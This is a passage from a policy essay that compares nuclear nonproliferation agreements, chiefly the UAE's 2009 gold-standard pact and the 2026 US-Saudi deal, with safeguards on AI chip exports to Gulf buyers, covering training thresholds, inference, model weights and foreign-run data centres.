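The buyer could also use the chips to run a model that someone else has trained. Suppose the model has a trillion weights of one byte each. It fits in the memory of eight chips, with room for its working data. Producing one word fragment takes about two operations per weight, or 2 × 10¹² operations. Chips usually achieve lower utilisation when generating text than when training a model, so assume 5 per cent. Each group of eight chips can produce 1,000 fragments a second, enough for 20 copies of the model to write 50 fragments a second each.

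The 35,000 chips make up 4,375 such groups, which could run about 87,500 copies at once. These copies could write more than 12 trillion fragments in the 33 days that the smaller training run would take. The actual number of copies could be several times lower or higher, partly because many models use only some of their weights for each fragment. Still, a buyer that kept a promise never to train a model could run tens of thousands of copies.

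### The growing role of inference and reinforcement learning

This matters more now than when governments first wrote training thresholds. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers improved their models from 2018 to 2023 mainly through more pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. OpenAI increased pre-training about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Developers then turned to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. They also began to let models reason for longer and make more attempts at each problem, which takes more inference.

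*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, the American threshold of 10²⁶ (since revoked) and the emerging British code, and finds that none of them covers inference. It suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if the model can reason at length or try many times. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but if they are even roughly right, a developer could reach that capability while staying well below both thresholds.

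In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord estimates from benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models that a developer typically needs 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. On these figures, a buyer that already has a good model should use its chips to run it. However, using 100 times more compute on each task would cut the 87,500 copies to 875.

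In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that extra inference often seems cheaper for tasks a model can already do. But it considers the data on RL limited, and notes that RL can teach a model tasks that no amount of inference would let it solve. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance (2025)* adds that many methods of using extra inference stop helping after a certain point, so a GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. Training probably still determines which tasks a model can do, even if inference determines how well and how often it does them.

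Reinforcement learning (RL) also makes it harder to tell training from inference, because much of it consists of generating and scoring answers. For each RL stage, the developers of *Thomson* set aside 32 extra chips to run a model that judged the answers, and counted them as training compute. An inspector who saw only those chips would see a model generating text, much as it would for a customer. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training (2026)* found that the best share of compute to spend on RL rose from about 20 per cent at 50 million weights to 28 per cent at 680 million. Frontier models are far larger, so the exact share for them is uncertain.

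Other figures point to the limits of a rule about single training runs. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of about 1 to 4 between training and inference compute, and expects it to shift further towards inference. It also says that RL needs less communication between machines, which makes it easier to spread a run over several sites. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that developers use most of their research compute on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. A limit on the size of each run would leave much of that work unrestricted.

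A licence based only on chip counts or peak operations would miss much of the growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The case for drawing the line at training has always depended on the assumption that AI progress will continue to require ever larger training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* makes this assumption and acknowledges that its proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or distributed training made it false. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 weakens the assumption but does not overturn it.

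### Model weights and fine-tuning

Model weights are the closest thing in AI to enriched uranium, since both are products of a long and expensive process. But weights are easy to copy, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds no obvious nuclear parallel to this. Bomb designs are easy to copy too, but a design alone has rarely been enough to build a bomb, whereas someone with moderate expertise can use copied weights. A model with a trillion weights would fit on a portable drive and would give off no radiation for an inspector to detect.

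A promise not to hold frontier weights would therefore be hard to verify, but most buyers would give up little by making it. They only want to use a model, and an American company can keep the weights and offer access over a network. *Superintelligence Strategy (2025)* combines the two kinds of control, with "compute security" to keep chips in legitimate hands and "information security" to protect weights and research.

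The main weakness of restricting frontier weights is that developers publish the weights of some very good models. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. A buyer that gave up frontier weights could still run an open model on the same chips.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, is a poor candidate for a ban. It takes little compute, and ordinary companies use it to adapt models to their own language or records. It can still be dangerous because, as Ansari finds, it can remove the safeguards built into a model, though controls on the surrounding platform may survive. A deal could instead require the buyer to fine-tune frontier models only through the American company's service, so that the buyer never receives the weights.

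### Running models and automating research

Most buyers want chips mainly to run models at scale, so a promise not to do so would defeat the purpose of the deal. The alternative is monitoring. Ansari assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference and finds that fifteen use technology already in commercial use. But none of them is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. This is a serious problem for chips sold directly to a state-backed company like Humain. The methods are more likely to work where an American company operates the data centre and the buyer is its customer.

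Automated AI research means using models to do the work of AI researchers, including designing better models. It could be a separate bottleneck if it let a country with modest chips catch up through better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research (2026)* argues that evading a ban on this research would usually require both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model, so denying access to either would help.

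*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests that an international agreement could limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and cap its score on tests of AI research. This would be a major sacrifice, because the model would probably be bad at ordinary programming too. Banning only AI research would have little effect on most buyers, but inspectors would have to read what the models were writing to distinguish that research from other software work.

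### The argument that no line exists

The strongest reason to doubt that AI has any counterpart to enrichment is that the same chips serve both civil and military purposes. According to an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024)*, bombs and AI models both need scarce physical inputs, but the sharp division between civil and military nuclear programmes "has no analogue for AI". Controls on uranium can stop at the power station, because nobody needs to check what a factory does with nuclear electricity. But if the concern is how a buyer uses AI chips, someone has to look at the work that the data centre's customers run on them, which reduces those customers' privacy.

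AI Frontiers adds that even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. This objection is hard to answer, because training a model with 10²⁶ operations has no effect comparable to the definite physical change from enriching uranium to 90 per cent.

But the dual-use argument is weaker than it seems, because centrifuges are dual-use as well. Nuclear negotiators never found a kind that could make only reactor fuel, and instead chose to restrict an activity that buyers could give up. Restrictions on AI chips would also cover only a small share of all chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites an estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are state-of-the-art AI chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and argues that the comparison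 can be useful even where it fails, because it helps to know which nuclear policies won't work for AI.

In a chip deal, the closest equivalent to giving up enrichment is probably a promise not to train models above a set size or hold the weights of frontier models. The buyer could still use frontier models through an American operator, which could watch for automated research. Open-weight models would remain a large gap because, unlike bomb material, a model only a few months behind the best can be downloaded.

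## Securing a binding pledge: the United Arab Emirates

The UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing in stages. It announced the decision as national policy in 2008, and by the end of 2009 it had put the ban into its own law and into its Section 123 agreement with the United States. Its promises on AI began in 2024 with a contract between Microsoft and G42, and the two governments announced their own framework a year later.

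### From a policy paper to a legal duty

Emirati officials spent six months on the white paper that set out the country's nuclear policy. They consulted the IAEA and the governments of France, the United States, Britain, Russia, China, Japan, Germany and South Korea, according to MEED's *UAE unveils nuclear white paper* (2008). Most of the countries that could sell the UAE a reactor therefore had a chance to comment before it chose a supplier. In its statement, the government renounced domestic enrichment and reprocessing "in favour of long-term arrangements for the external supply of nuclear fuel", according to Emirates 24/7's *Nuclear white paper released*.

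The UAE gave up little at the time by making this renunciation. In a paper sent to Congress with the final agreement, the State Department observed that the UAE had almost no nuclear science or technology of its own and expected to hire a foreign consortium to build and run its first plants (reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States*, 2009). The UAE's envoy to the IAEA argued that the international fuel market was "mature and diverse" enough to rely on, according to The National's *New law sets UAE's nuclear age in motion*.

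But a government can drop a policy whenever it likes. The Arms Control Association reported in 2009 that Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had also agreed not to pursue sensitive nuclear technologies, in preliminary arrangements with the United States in 2008. Saudi Arabia has since refused to make that promise binding.

The first version of the UAE's Section 123 agreement had no explicit ban either. When the two governments signed it in January 2009, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice praised the UAE's reliance on imported fuel as "a powerful and timely model", according to NucNet's *UAE and US Sign 123 Agreement on Nuclear Energy*. The Arms Control Association dates the phrase "gold standard" to that signing. The two governments then revised the agreement, mainly to add the ban, and signed the new version on 21 May 2009.

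Article 7 bars the UAE from possessing "sensitive nuclear facilities" within its territory or carrying out any activity there that relates to enrichment or reprocessing. The ban applies wherever the uranium or technology comes from, which closes the gap in Section 123's seventh criterion. The definition of a sensitive facility also covers plants that make plutonium fuel or heavy water, which lets some reactors run on natural uranium. However, the article applies only within the UAE. As written, it would not stop an Emirati fund from buying a share in an enrichment company abroad.

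The UAE put the same ban into domestic law. Its *Federal Decretal Law No. (6) of 2009* (2009) prohibits anyone from designing, building, developing or operating an enrichment or reprocessing plant in the country, including in its free zones, where many foreign companies have their offices. To enrich uranium, the UAE would therefore have to change its own law as well as the agreement.

The agreement also barred the United States from licensing any exports under it until the UAE brought into force the Additional Protocol on inspections that it had signed with the IAEA in April 2009. No earlier American nuclear agreement had included such a requirement. The UAE also had to end its Small Quantities Protocol, which suspends most of the detailed safeguards rules for countries with very little nuclear material.

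If the UAE materially violates Article 7, the United States can stop cooperating, demand its supplies back, and terminate the agreement with 90 days' notice. These rights go further than Section 123's fourth criterion, since building an enrichment plant would be enough to trigger them. The United States must first consider whether the violation was deliberate and try to give the UAE time to correct an accidental one. It must also pay fair market value for anything it takes back.

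The agreement lasts 30 years, but the ban in Article 7 continues after the agreement expires or is terminated, for as long as the UAE holds supplies covered by the agreement, unless both governments decide that these are no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity. Even without a violation, the United States can require the removal of covered plutonium or enriched uranium if it sees exceptional proliferation concerns.

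### What the UAE gained

The agreement entered into force on 17 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program* (2009). Later that month, the UAE chose a South Korean consortium to build four reactors at Barakah, on the coast west of Abu Dhabi. The last reactor began commercial operation in 2024, and the plant can supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. Although no American company won the main contract, the project depended on the Section 123 agreement because the Korean design derives from American technology and the project used American components.

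The fuel assurance was fairly weak. The United States promised to "endeavor" to take necessary and feasible steps to ensure a reliable supply, including timely exports, but it did not guarantee any fuel. A separate clause could help the UAE build up a reserve. It requires the two governments, when they decide how much fuel the UAE may hold, to take into account that the country cannot make its own.

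The United States also lets the UAE send its used fuel to France or Britain for storage or reprocessing without asking for approval each time, but the UAE needs American consent before it can bring back any plutonium. The State Department accepted that a country without reprocessing has fewer ways to deal with its used fuel. It also saw an advantage for nonproliferation in moving the material out of the Middle East.

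The United States also promised not to seek "any commercial or economic advantage" by withholding its consent to activities such as storage, retransfer or reprocessing. Without such a promise, a supplier could use its veto over a buyer's fuel to win contracts. The promise has become more interesting since the chip deals.

The political gain is harder to measure. *US UAE Nuclear Cooperation* (Stein, 2009) described continuing concern about the UAE's human rights record, lax export controls and relationship with Iran. The Obama administration and some foreign policy leaders in Congress nevertheless thought that the UAE's transparency and its promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel were strong enough to prevent proliferation. Supporters could also point out that the promise was legally binding. A statement in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-331* called it "not merely a pledge"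 because Article 7 of the agreement prohibited both activities. Congress let the review period run out in October without blocking the agreement.

### The equal-terms clause

Because the UAE accepted the ban first, a neighbour could later have negotiated a better deal. The Agreed Minute, an annex that is legally part of the agreement, addresses this risk. In it, the United States confirms that the UAE's terms will be no less favourable than those it gives any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons in a peaceful nuclear cooperation agreement. Negotiators took the idea from the 1981 US agreement with Egypt.

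If a neighbour gets better terms, the UAE can ask for full details, as far as American law and the other agreement allow. It can then request consultations on "the possibility of amending" its own agreement to restore equality. The UAE is entitled only to information and talks, although Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, summarises the provision as permission to revise the agreement. Article 7 stays in force during and after those talks unless both governments agree to change it. An amended agreement would also have to go to Congress.

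The UAE has raised the issue of fairness before. The 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to keep a limited enrichment programme. That October, the Associated Press reported that the UAE's ambassador had told a senior member of Congress his country no longer felt bound by its promise. The embassy responded that the government had not formally changed its position. The equal-terms clause did not apply in any case, because the Iran deal was not a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States.

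The clause covers agreements like the Saudi one of July 2026. Once that agreement is in force, the UAE will probably have good grounds to request consultations, because the text leaves open the possibility of enrichment in Saudi Arabia. Washington could answer that it has not yet granted anything, since enrichment would require a two-year study and then written consent. That answer would not work for inspections, because the UAE had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before it could receive American exports, and Saudi Arabia does not have to.

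The UAE may still decide that enrichment is not worthwhile. Menton notes that most states have found it cheaper to buy enriched uranium than to make it. She also mentions the danger of Iranian retaliation against a Saudi enrichment plant, and an Emirati plant would face the same danger. The UAE could instead use the clause to bargain for something else, such as firmer fuel guarantees.

An equal-terms clause makes it easier for the first buyer to accept strict conditions, but every later concession to a neighbour puts those conditions at risk. The clause would have mattered less if other countries had accepted the same conditions, as President Obama hoped when he told Congress that the agreement could be a model for the region. Of the 26 American agreements in force, only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the gold standard, according to Menton. Taiwan, which depends heavily on American arms,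 accepted the ban in 2013. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) contrasts these binding commitments with the purely political ones that Mexico and Vietnam made to buy their fuel on the international market.

### The UAE's commitments on AI

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Chavez explains that this is a contract between the two companies, despite its name, although both governments helped negotiate it. It commits the companies to obey American export control law, raise security standards and prevent Microsoft's technology from being diverted. A joint compliance committee is meant to meet every quarter. The agreement provides for financial penalties and for arbitration in London, so that Microsoft would not have to rely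 on Emirati courts.

The companies have not released the text. According to public reports, G42 must check its customers' identities and exclude Chinese entities. Microsoft has said it also considered a "vault within a vault", a separate area inside a data centre that would isolate advanced chips and model weights physically and electronically.

The agreement appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs in G42's data centres and to exclude G42's other AI projects, including some that use Microsoft technology. The American export approval of September 2024 also applied only to a facility that Microsoft operates.

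The government framework of May 2025 is broader but less definite. The UAE committed in general terms to adopt security rules compatible with American safeguards, particularly against diversion. By October 2025, Chavez found, the two sides had still not settled the detailed conditions or how to enforce them. He listed terms expected in the export licences, including a ban on Chinese technology and personnel, requirements for logs and audits, and a right of inspection for American officials.

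The framework also included an Emirati commitment, recorded in a White House fact sheet on President Trump's visit, to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. In the nuclear agreement, by contrast, the United States promised not to use its consent rights for commercial gain. The investment may well benefit both countries, but it does not make the chips in Abu Dhabi more secure.

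Later approvals have not set uniform terms. A licence's conditions normally cover only the chips exported under it, so any chips that G42 bought under its November 2025 approval may be subject to different terms from the chips it receives under the July 2026 exemption.

### How the two sets of promises compare

| | Nuclear agreement, 2009 | Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | Framework of May 2025 and later approvals |
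|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | The two governments | Two companies | The two governments for the framework; companies for the licences |
| Public text | Yes | No | Announcements and BIS rules, but few detailed security terms |
| Activity given up | Enrichment and reprocessing anywhere in the UAE | No type of AI work, as far as is known | No type of AI work, as far as is known |
| Verification | The IAEA, with American inspection as a fallback | A joint committee of the two companies | BIS, with reports from the companies |
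| Consequences of a breach | The United States may end cooperation, demand its supplies back and terminate | Financial penalties and arbitration in London | BIS may withhold exports and penalise companies under the EAR |
| Duration | 30 years, and longer for the ban if supplies remain | Not public | G42's exemption lapses in April 2027 unless BIS extends it |

The two promises differ in scope because different parties made them. The UAE government can forbid, and has forbidden, enrichment by every company and agency in the country. G42 can make promises only about its own operations, and its agreement with Microsoft covers only some of those. The agreement would not bind a state body that obtained chips through another supplier.

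Verification differs in a similar way. The IAEA inspects all nuclear activity in the UAE and is independent of both governments' commercial interests. If the agency stopped applying safeguards, the United States could review the design of facilities, demand records, and send inspectors to install monitoring devices and take measurements. The Microsoft–G42 committee consists of business partners who would both lose money if they reported a serious violation. BIS does not have that conflict of interest, but it can check only what its rules and licences allow it to see.

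Anyone can read Article 7 and ask whether the UAE has an enrichment plant, but without the text of the Microsoft–G42 agreement, outsiders cannot tell whether a particular use of the chips would break it. The companies have legitimate reasons to keep some security measures secret, since describing them could help someone get around them. That does not explain why they would need to hide the list of prohibited uses or the penalties.

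### Has the UAE repeated its nuclear success?

UAE officials present the two commitments as parts of the same record. UAE Embassy's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* describes the nuclear pledge as voluntary and the "gold standard", a phrase the ambassador later applied to AI. The officials have a reasonable argument. In 2009, critics worried that American technology might leak through the UAE to Iran, and in 2024 that it might leak to China. Both times, Emirati institutions accepted more restrictions than they had to. G42, for example, agreed to screen its business partners against the American government's list of restricted parties and removed its Huawei equipment, although its agreement with Microsoft required neither step, according to Chavez.

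The AI arrangement is also stronger than the nuclear one in one respect. Under the preliminary 2025 understanding, American companies were to operate four-fifths of the chips. For those chips, the operator's power to cut off a customer may provide much of the protection that a renunciation would. The United States has no such control over the reactors at Barakah.

However, the known AI commitments lack the main element of the 2009 nuclear agreement. In that agreement, the UAE gave up the activity that would have brought it closest to a bomb, so even a complete break with Washington would leave it with reactors but no plant for making bomb material. The AI commitments mostly concern who else might gain access to the technology. They do not stop G42 from training a model of any size on its own chips or from holding the weights of a frontier model. If relations broke down, the UAE could have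 tens of thousands of working chips and the staff to use them. Chavez warns that without effective oversight and continuing American leverage, such projects could end up using American technology without being aligned with American interests.

A comparable promise would also require the UAE to give up much more today. It had no enrichment industry in 2009, but it now has an AI industry, and a state research institute in Abu Dhabi has released its own Falcon language models since 2023. The UAE would probably refuse a limit on training that was too low to allow this work. Falcon models have used far less compute than the largest American ones, so an acceptable limit seems possible for now, but it will become harder to negotiate if the UAE's ambitions grow along with its supply of chips.

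The embassy's comparison therefore holds for the UAE's willingness to accept conditions, but not for what those conditions achieve. They may be quite effective against smuggling and Chinese access, but they offer little protection against what the UAE itself might do with advanced AI. The nuclear agreement suggests that it isn't too late to ask for more, since negotiators added Article 7 after the two governments had signed a version without it. BIS must decide by April 2027 whether to extend G42's exemption, and could make a published commitment from the Emirati government a condition of the extension.

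## When the buyer refuses the pledge: Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia once seemed ready to make the same pledge as the UAE. In its non-binding 2008 memorandum with the United States, it said it intended "to rely on existing international markets for nuclear fuel services" instead of enriching or reprocessing, according to an older edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. But in formal talks on a Section 123 agreement in 2012 and 2018, Saudi Arabia refused to make that intention legally binding. It also refused to adopt the Additional Protocol. In July 2026 it obtained an agreement without doing either.

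### Why Saudi Arabia refused

As a member of the NPT, Saudi Arabia has the right to enrich uranium for civilian use under IAEA safeguards, and the gold standard would require it to give that right up. But that right does not oblige the United States to help, and the UAE had the same right when it gave up enrichment.

Saudi officials also want to use the kingdom's own uranium. In 2023 the energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, described plans for the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including fuel for export. The economic case looks weak. The Arms Control Association cites a joint publication in which the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency called Saudi deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine. The kingdom currently plans only two large reactors, and even if mining became profitable, it could send its uranium abroad for enrichment.

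Rivalry with Iran is probably a stronger motive. After the 2015 deal let Iran keep some enrichment, it was harder to persuade Saudi Arabia to accept none. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". Such statements help explain why the kingdom wants to keep the option of enrichment, but they are also the best reason for the United States to deny it.

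Saudi officials objected to the Additional Protocol partly on religious grounds. They argued that it could give non-Muslims access to the kingdom's holy sites, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, a collection of comments by Columbia University scholars.

As a compromise, the Biden administration reportedly offered in 2023 to put an enrichment plant on Saudi territory that the United States would run and control, according to Just Security. The offer was part of a larger deal in which Saudi Arabia would recognise Israel. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that the October 2023 attack on Israel halted the talks. The Trump administration resumed them and announced in November 2025 that it had completed the negotiations. In a report to Congress that month, it confirmed that it would not insist on the Additional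 Protocol.

### The route to enrichment

Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the agreement on 20 July 2026, and Prince Abdulaziz signed it two days later. The administration sent the text to Congress on 24 August as House Document 119-191. The agreement has a 30-year term, like the UAE's, but no equivalent of the UAE's Article 7.

The agreement postpones the decision on enrichment until the two governments complete a two-year Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study. They can then agree in writing to let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium that the United States has supplied or that comes from American equipment, but any transfer of technology would need separate arrangements. During the study, any development or demonstration of the technology would take place in the United States.

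Early press reports suggested that the study would mainly consider whether enrichment made commercial sense. Nephew (2026), in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, points out that the study must also consider American national interests and the risk of proliferation. He welcomes the inclusion of conversion, the step that prepares uranium for enrichment, because a country that can produce large quantities of feed material could divert some of it to a secret plant.

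If the two governments approve an enrichment plant, it may enrich uranium to no more than 5 per cent at first. A second joint study could lead them to raise the limit to just under 20 per cent, the level that some advanced reactors use. By Holdren's figures, centrifuges that start with 20 per cent enriched uranium can produce bomb material in roughly a third of the time they need when starting from 5 per cent.

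Scholars at the Center on Global Energy Policy think the decision will probably fall to the next American administration because of the review by Congress, the required approval from the IAEA's Board of Governors and the two-year study.

The requirement for written consent gives the United States a veto over enrichment that involves its own supplies. Another clause is supposed to extend US influence to the rest of the Saudi programme. Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "Qualified Suppliers" on reactors, fuel and every other part of the fuel cycle. These include companies licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and any others that both governments accept. If Saudi Arabia keeps to this, it cannot simply buy an enrichment plant from a less demanding country.

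But the administration has kept two side letters confidential, although Congress has received them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), press reports on one letter suggest that Saudi Arabia may choose foreign companies that offer more competitive terms. The Wall Street Journal also reported that if the study does not support an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could enrich on its own or with another supplier after ten years. The public text contains no such provision. If these reports are accurate, the American veto is considerably weaker than the public text suggests.

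### Inspections at covered sites

In place of the Additional Protocol, the United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out. The agency's board must approve the agreement before any nuclear cooperation begins. The agreement adds to the safeguards Saudi Arabia already accepts on its declared nuclear material, but only at "covered sites", where the two countries work together.

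Saudi Arabia must give the IAEA a list of these sites, describe what each building contains, report relevant imports and exports, and provide a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle activities. The first declarations are due within 180 days, with updates every year. Inspectors can enter a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. They can also take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of undeclared work.

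These are useful powers, and some of them resemble those in the Additional Protocol. The difference is mainly where inspectors can use them:

| Place or method | Bilateral safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| An enrichment plant built with American help | Short-notice access | Short-notice access |
| A uranium mine or mill that Saudi Arabia runs alone | No access | Access |
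| A Saudi centrifuge workshop that contains no uranium | No access outside covered sites | Access |
| A suspected undeclared site | Consultations, but no clear right of access | Access to resolve questions |
| Environmental sampling across a wide area | No | Yes |

A government planning a secret bomb programme would probably not put it at a site it had declared for cooperation with the United States. Iraq and North Korea demonstrated this problem in the early 1990s, and the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol in response. The State Department notes in its unclassified Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement on the Saudi agreement that Saudi Arabia declined to comment on reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al Uyaynah. The Arms Control Association finds no evidence that the kingdom has violated the NPT, but the new arrangement would do little to help inspectors settle such a question.

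Under Saudi Arabia's existing safeguards agreement, the IAEA can still request a special inspection beyond the declared sites, but the Center on Global Energy Policy notes that the agency has rarely, if ever, used this power. The center also expects that the IAEA would be unable to reach its "broader conclusion", a finding that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

### How a black box would work

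In a "black box" enrichment plant, the host country provides the site and receives enriched uranium but does not learn how the centrifuges work, to keep it from reproducing the technology. Under the plan journalists described, the United States would build and operate the plant, and Saudi staff would have no direct access to the technology.

This protection matters because Saudi engineers who had built and repaired centrifuges in a declared plant would keep those skills and could use them in a hidden one. American staff would also make the declared plant harder to misuse. To produce bomb material, someone would have to reconnect the centrifuges or feed enriched uranium back through them, and the staff would probably notice.

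Experts disagree about how much of this the agreement guarantees. Nephew argues that its ban on transferring "restricted data", a legal category that includes information on how to produce bomb material, makes a black box legally necessary, since Americans could not lawfully explain the enrichment process to their hosts. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) objects that the agreement contains no black-box terms and that the governments would have to negotiate them separately, if they did so at all. These points are compatible, because the ban restricts what Americans may tell Saudi Arabia but does not determine who guards the plant, who may enter it or what happens to the centrifuges in a crisis.

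Some information could leak even with strict rules. The Saudi nuclear regulator may need details of the plant to approve it, and the government would have to provide information for its declarations to the IAEA. Information could also leak through the joint study. A black box also would not stop Saudi Arabia from developing its own centrifuges elsewhere.

The larger danger is that the host seizes the plant. An article in the Washington Examiner (2026) cites Saudi Arabia's 1980 nationalisation of Aramco, the American-owned oil company, and warns that a future president might have to consider military action to stop the kingdom from using a captured plant. Skilled operators could in theory turn reactor fuel into material for a bomb within days, but a government that had never operated the machines would probably need much longer and might break many of them. The black box would therefore delay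 the kingdom after a seizure, but nobody can say with confidence for how long.

### The President's conditions

On 23 July, one day after the announcement, President Trump wrote on his social media platform that "there will be no enrichment of material", as FDD's *Trump Throws Cold Water on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reports. He also made the deal "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the agreements under which the UAE, Bahrain and other states recognised Israel from 2020. Wright had told Fox News in November 2025 that there was "no enrichment" in the deal, although he may have been referring only to that month's joint declaration.

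The text contains neither condition. Trump's statement on enrichment is true in the limited sense that Saudi Arabia gets no permission to enrich when the agreement takes effect, and he can refuse the written consent it would need while he is in office. But a later president could grant that consent through the agreement's procedure, and a social media post does not bind that president to refuse.

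Recognition of Israel is a separate political condition. Saudi Arabia has traditionally linked it to Palestinian statehood and has not publicly responded to Trump's demand. According to Nephew, Trump delayed sending the agreement to Congress over this issue, and the White House says he could still shelve the deal because of it. The pro-Israel lobbying group AIPAC (2026) has urged Congress to reject the agreement unless the administration can explain why the terms fall short of the President's promises.

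### Reject it, or approve it with limits?

The Arms Control Association wants the Senate to pass a resolution of disapproval. Zengerle (2026) reported in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* that the resolution's sponsors expected a vote in early December. The association mainly objects that the pact provides for only limited inspections and opens a route to enrichment in a country whose leaders have threatened to build a bomb. It adds that Iran is unlikely to accept a halt to enrichment and the Additional Protocol if its neighbour does not have to accept similar terms. It also argues that the safeguards fall short of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's conditions for enrichment exports.

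The association also doubts the commercial benefits. American reactors will probably cost more and take longer to build than Russian or South Korean ones, so American companies may not win the contracts. The United States also has too little enrichment capacity for its own reactors, and U.S. law will bar imports of Russian fuel after 2028. Building a plant in Saudi Arabia could divert equipment from projects at home.

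In Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026), Robert Einhorn argues for approving the deal with measures to reduce the risks. An earlier Brookings proposal, *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement*, suggested that Saudi Arabia invest in an enrichment business in the United States while American companies led construction of the kingdom's first reactors. Saudi Arabia would then have a financial stake in enrichment without a plant on its territory. This seems safer than a black box, but it would not satisfy a government that wants to match Iran's capabilities.

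Scholars at the Center on Global Energy Policy describe other limits that could make cooperation safer. The United States could supply only large conventional reactors, whose fuel is enriched to about 5 per cent, and avoid designs that need nearly 20 per cent. This would leave Saudi Arabia without a civilian reason to raise the enrichment limit. The two governments could also agree how to handle used fuel, to reduce the risk that the kingdom extracts plutonium from it. One of the scholars argues that decades of training and regulatory work with American institutions would give Washington influence it might lack if another country supplied the reactors.

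The supporters have a reasonable case on enrichment, because the United States can still refuse. The critics' case is stronger on inspections. The supporters rely heavily on Saudi Arabia having no important nuclear activity outside its cooperation with American suppliers, but the safeguards do not let the IAEA check this properly. Congress could address that weakness directly by making the Additional Protocol a condition of American exports.

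### A data centre run by a foreign company

The Saudi negotiations offer a compromise for a buyer that will not renounce an activity, which is to let it take place in the buyer's country but under foreign control. Chip deals already use similar arrangements, as at Stargate UAE and in most of the capacity planned for Qatar. The closest parallel to a black box is probably the isolated "vault within a vault" that Microsoft considered for G42's data centres.

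If Saudi Arabia refused to pledge to limit training to 10²⁶ operations per model, the United States could offer to let Humain commission larger training runs at a data centre in the kingdom run by an American company. The company would schedule the work, keep the records and hold the finished weights. Humain could use the model but not copy it. The governments could also adopt the nuclear agreement's two-stage limit, with an initial ceiling that could rise only after a joint study and written consent.

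A country can't learn how to manufacture an Nvidia chip by examining one, so the chips need less secrecy than centrifuges do. The model weights need more because they are so easy to copy, but the operator could encrypt them and keep the keys outside the country. A host that seized the building could not then read the weights unless it had copied them while the chips were using them.

Seized chips, however, would be more useful than seized centrifuges. Humain's engineers will already know how to run GPUs, and they could load an open-weight model soon after taking control. An American operator can therefore protect a particular model well, but it can do much less to stop the host from using the hardware for something else.

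A limit on training would also be harder to verify than a limit on enrichment. An IAEA inspector can measure the share of uranium-235 in a sample from an enrichment plant. No comparable sample would show how many operations went into training a model, so BIS would depend mainly on the operator's records. The operator, like Microsoft on its joint committee with G42, would stand to lose money by reporting a violation.

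The biggest problem, which also weakens the covered-sites arrangement, is that an American company can control only the data centre it operates. Humain may buy 35,000 chips for itself, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Saudi Arabia has no known enrichment plant, so a black-box plant could at least be the only one in the country. To achieve something similar with compute, the United States would have to extend the training limit to Humain's own chips or stop selling chips directly to Humain.

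## Making exceptions and facing rival suppliers: India and after

Supporters of the Saudi agreement often argue that if the United States refused to help, Russia or China would help instead, with fewer safeguards. A buyer can also win an exception because Washington wants it as a partner. India won one in 2008, even though it had nuclear weapons, had never joined the NPT and kept much of its nuclear programme closed to inspectors.

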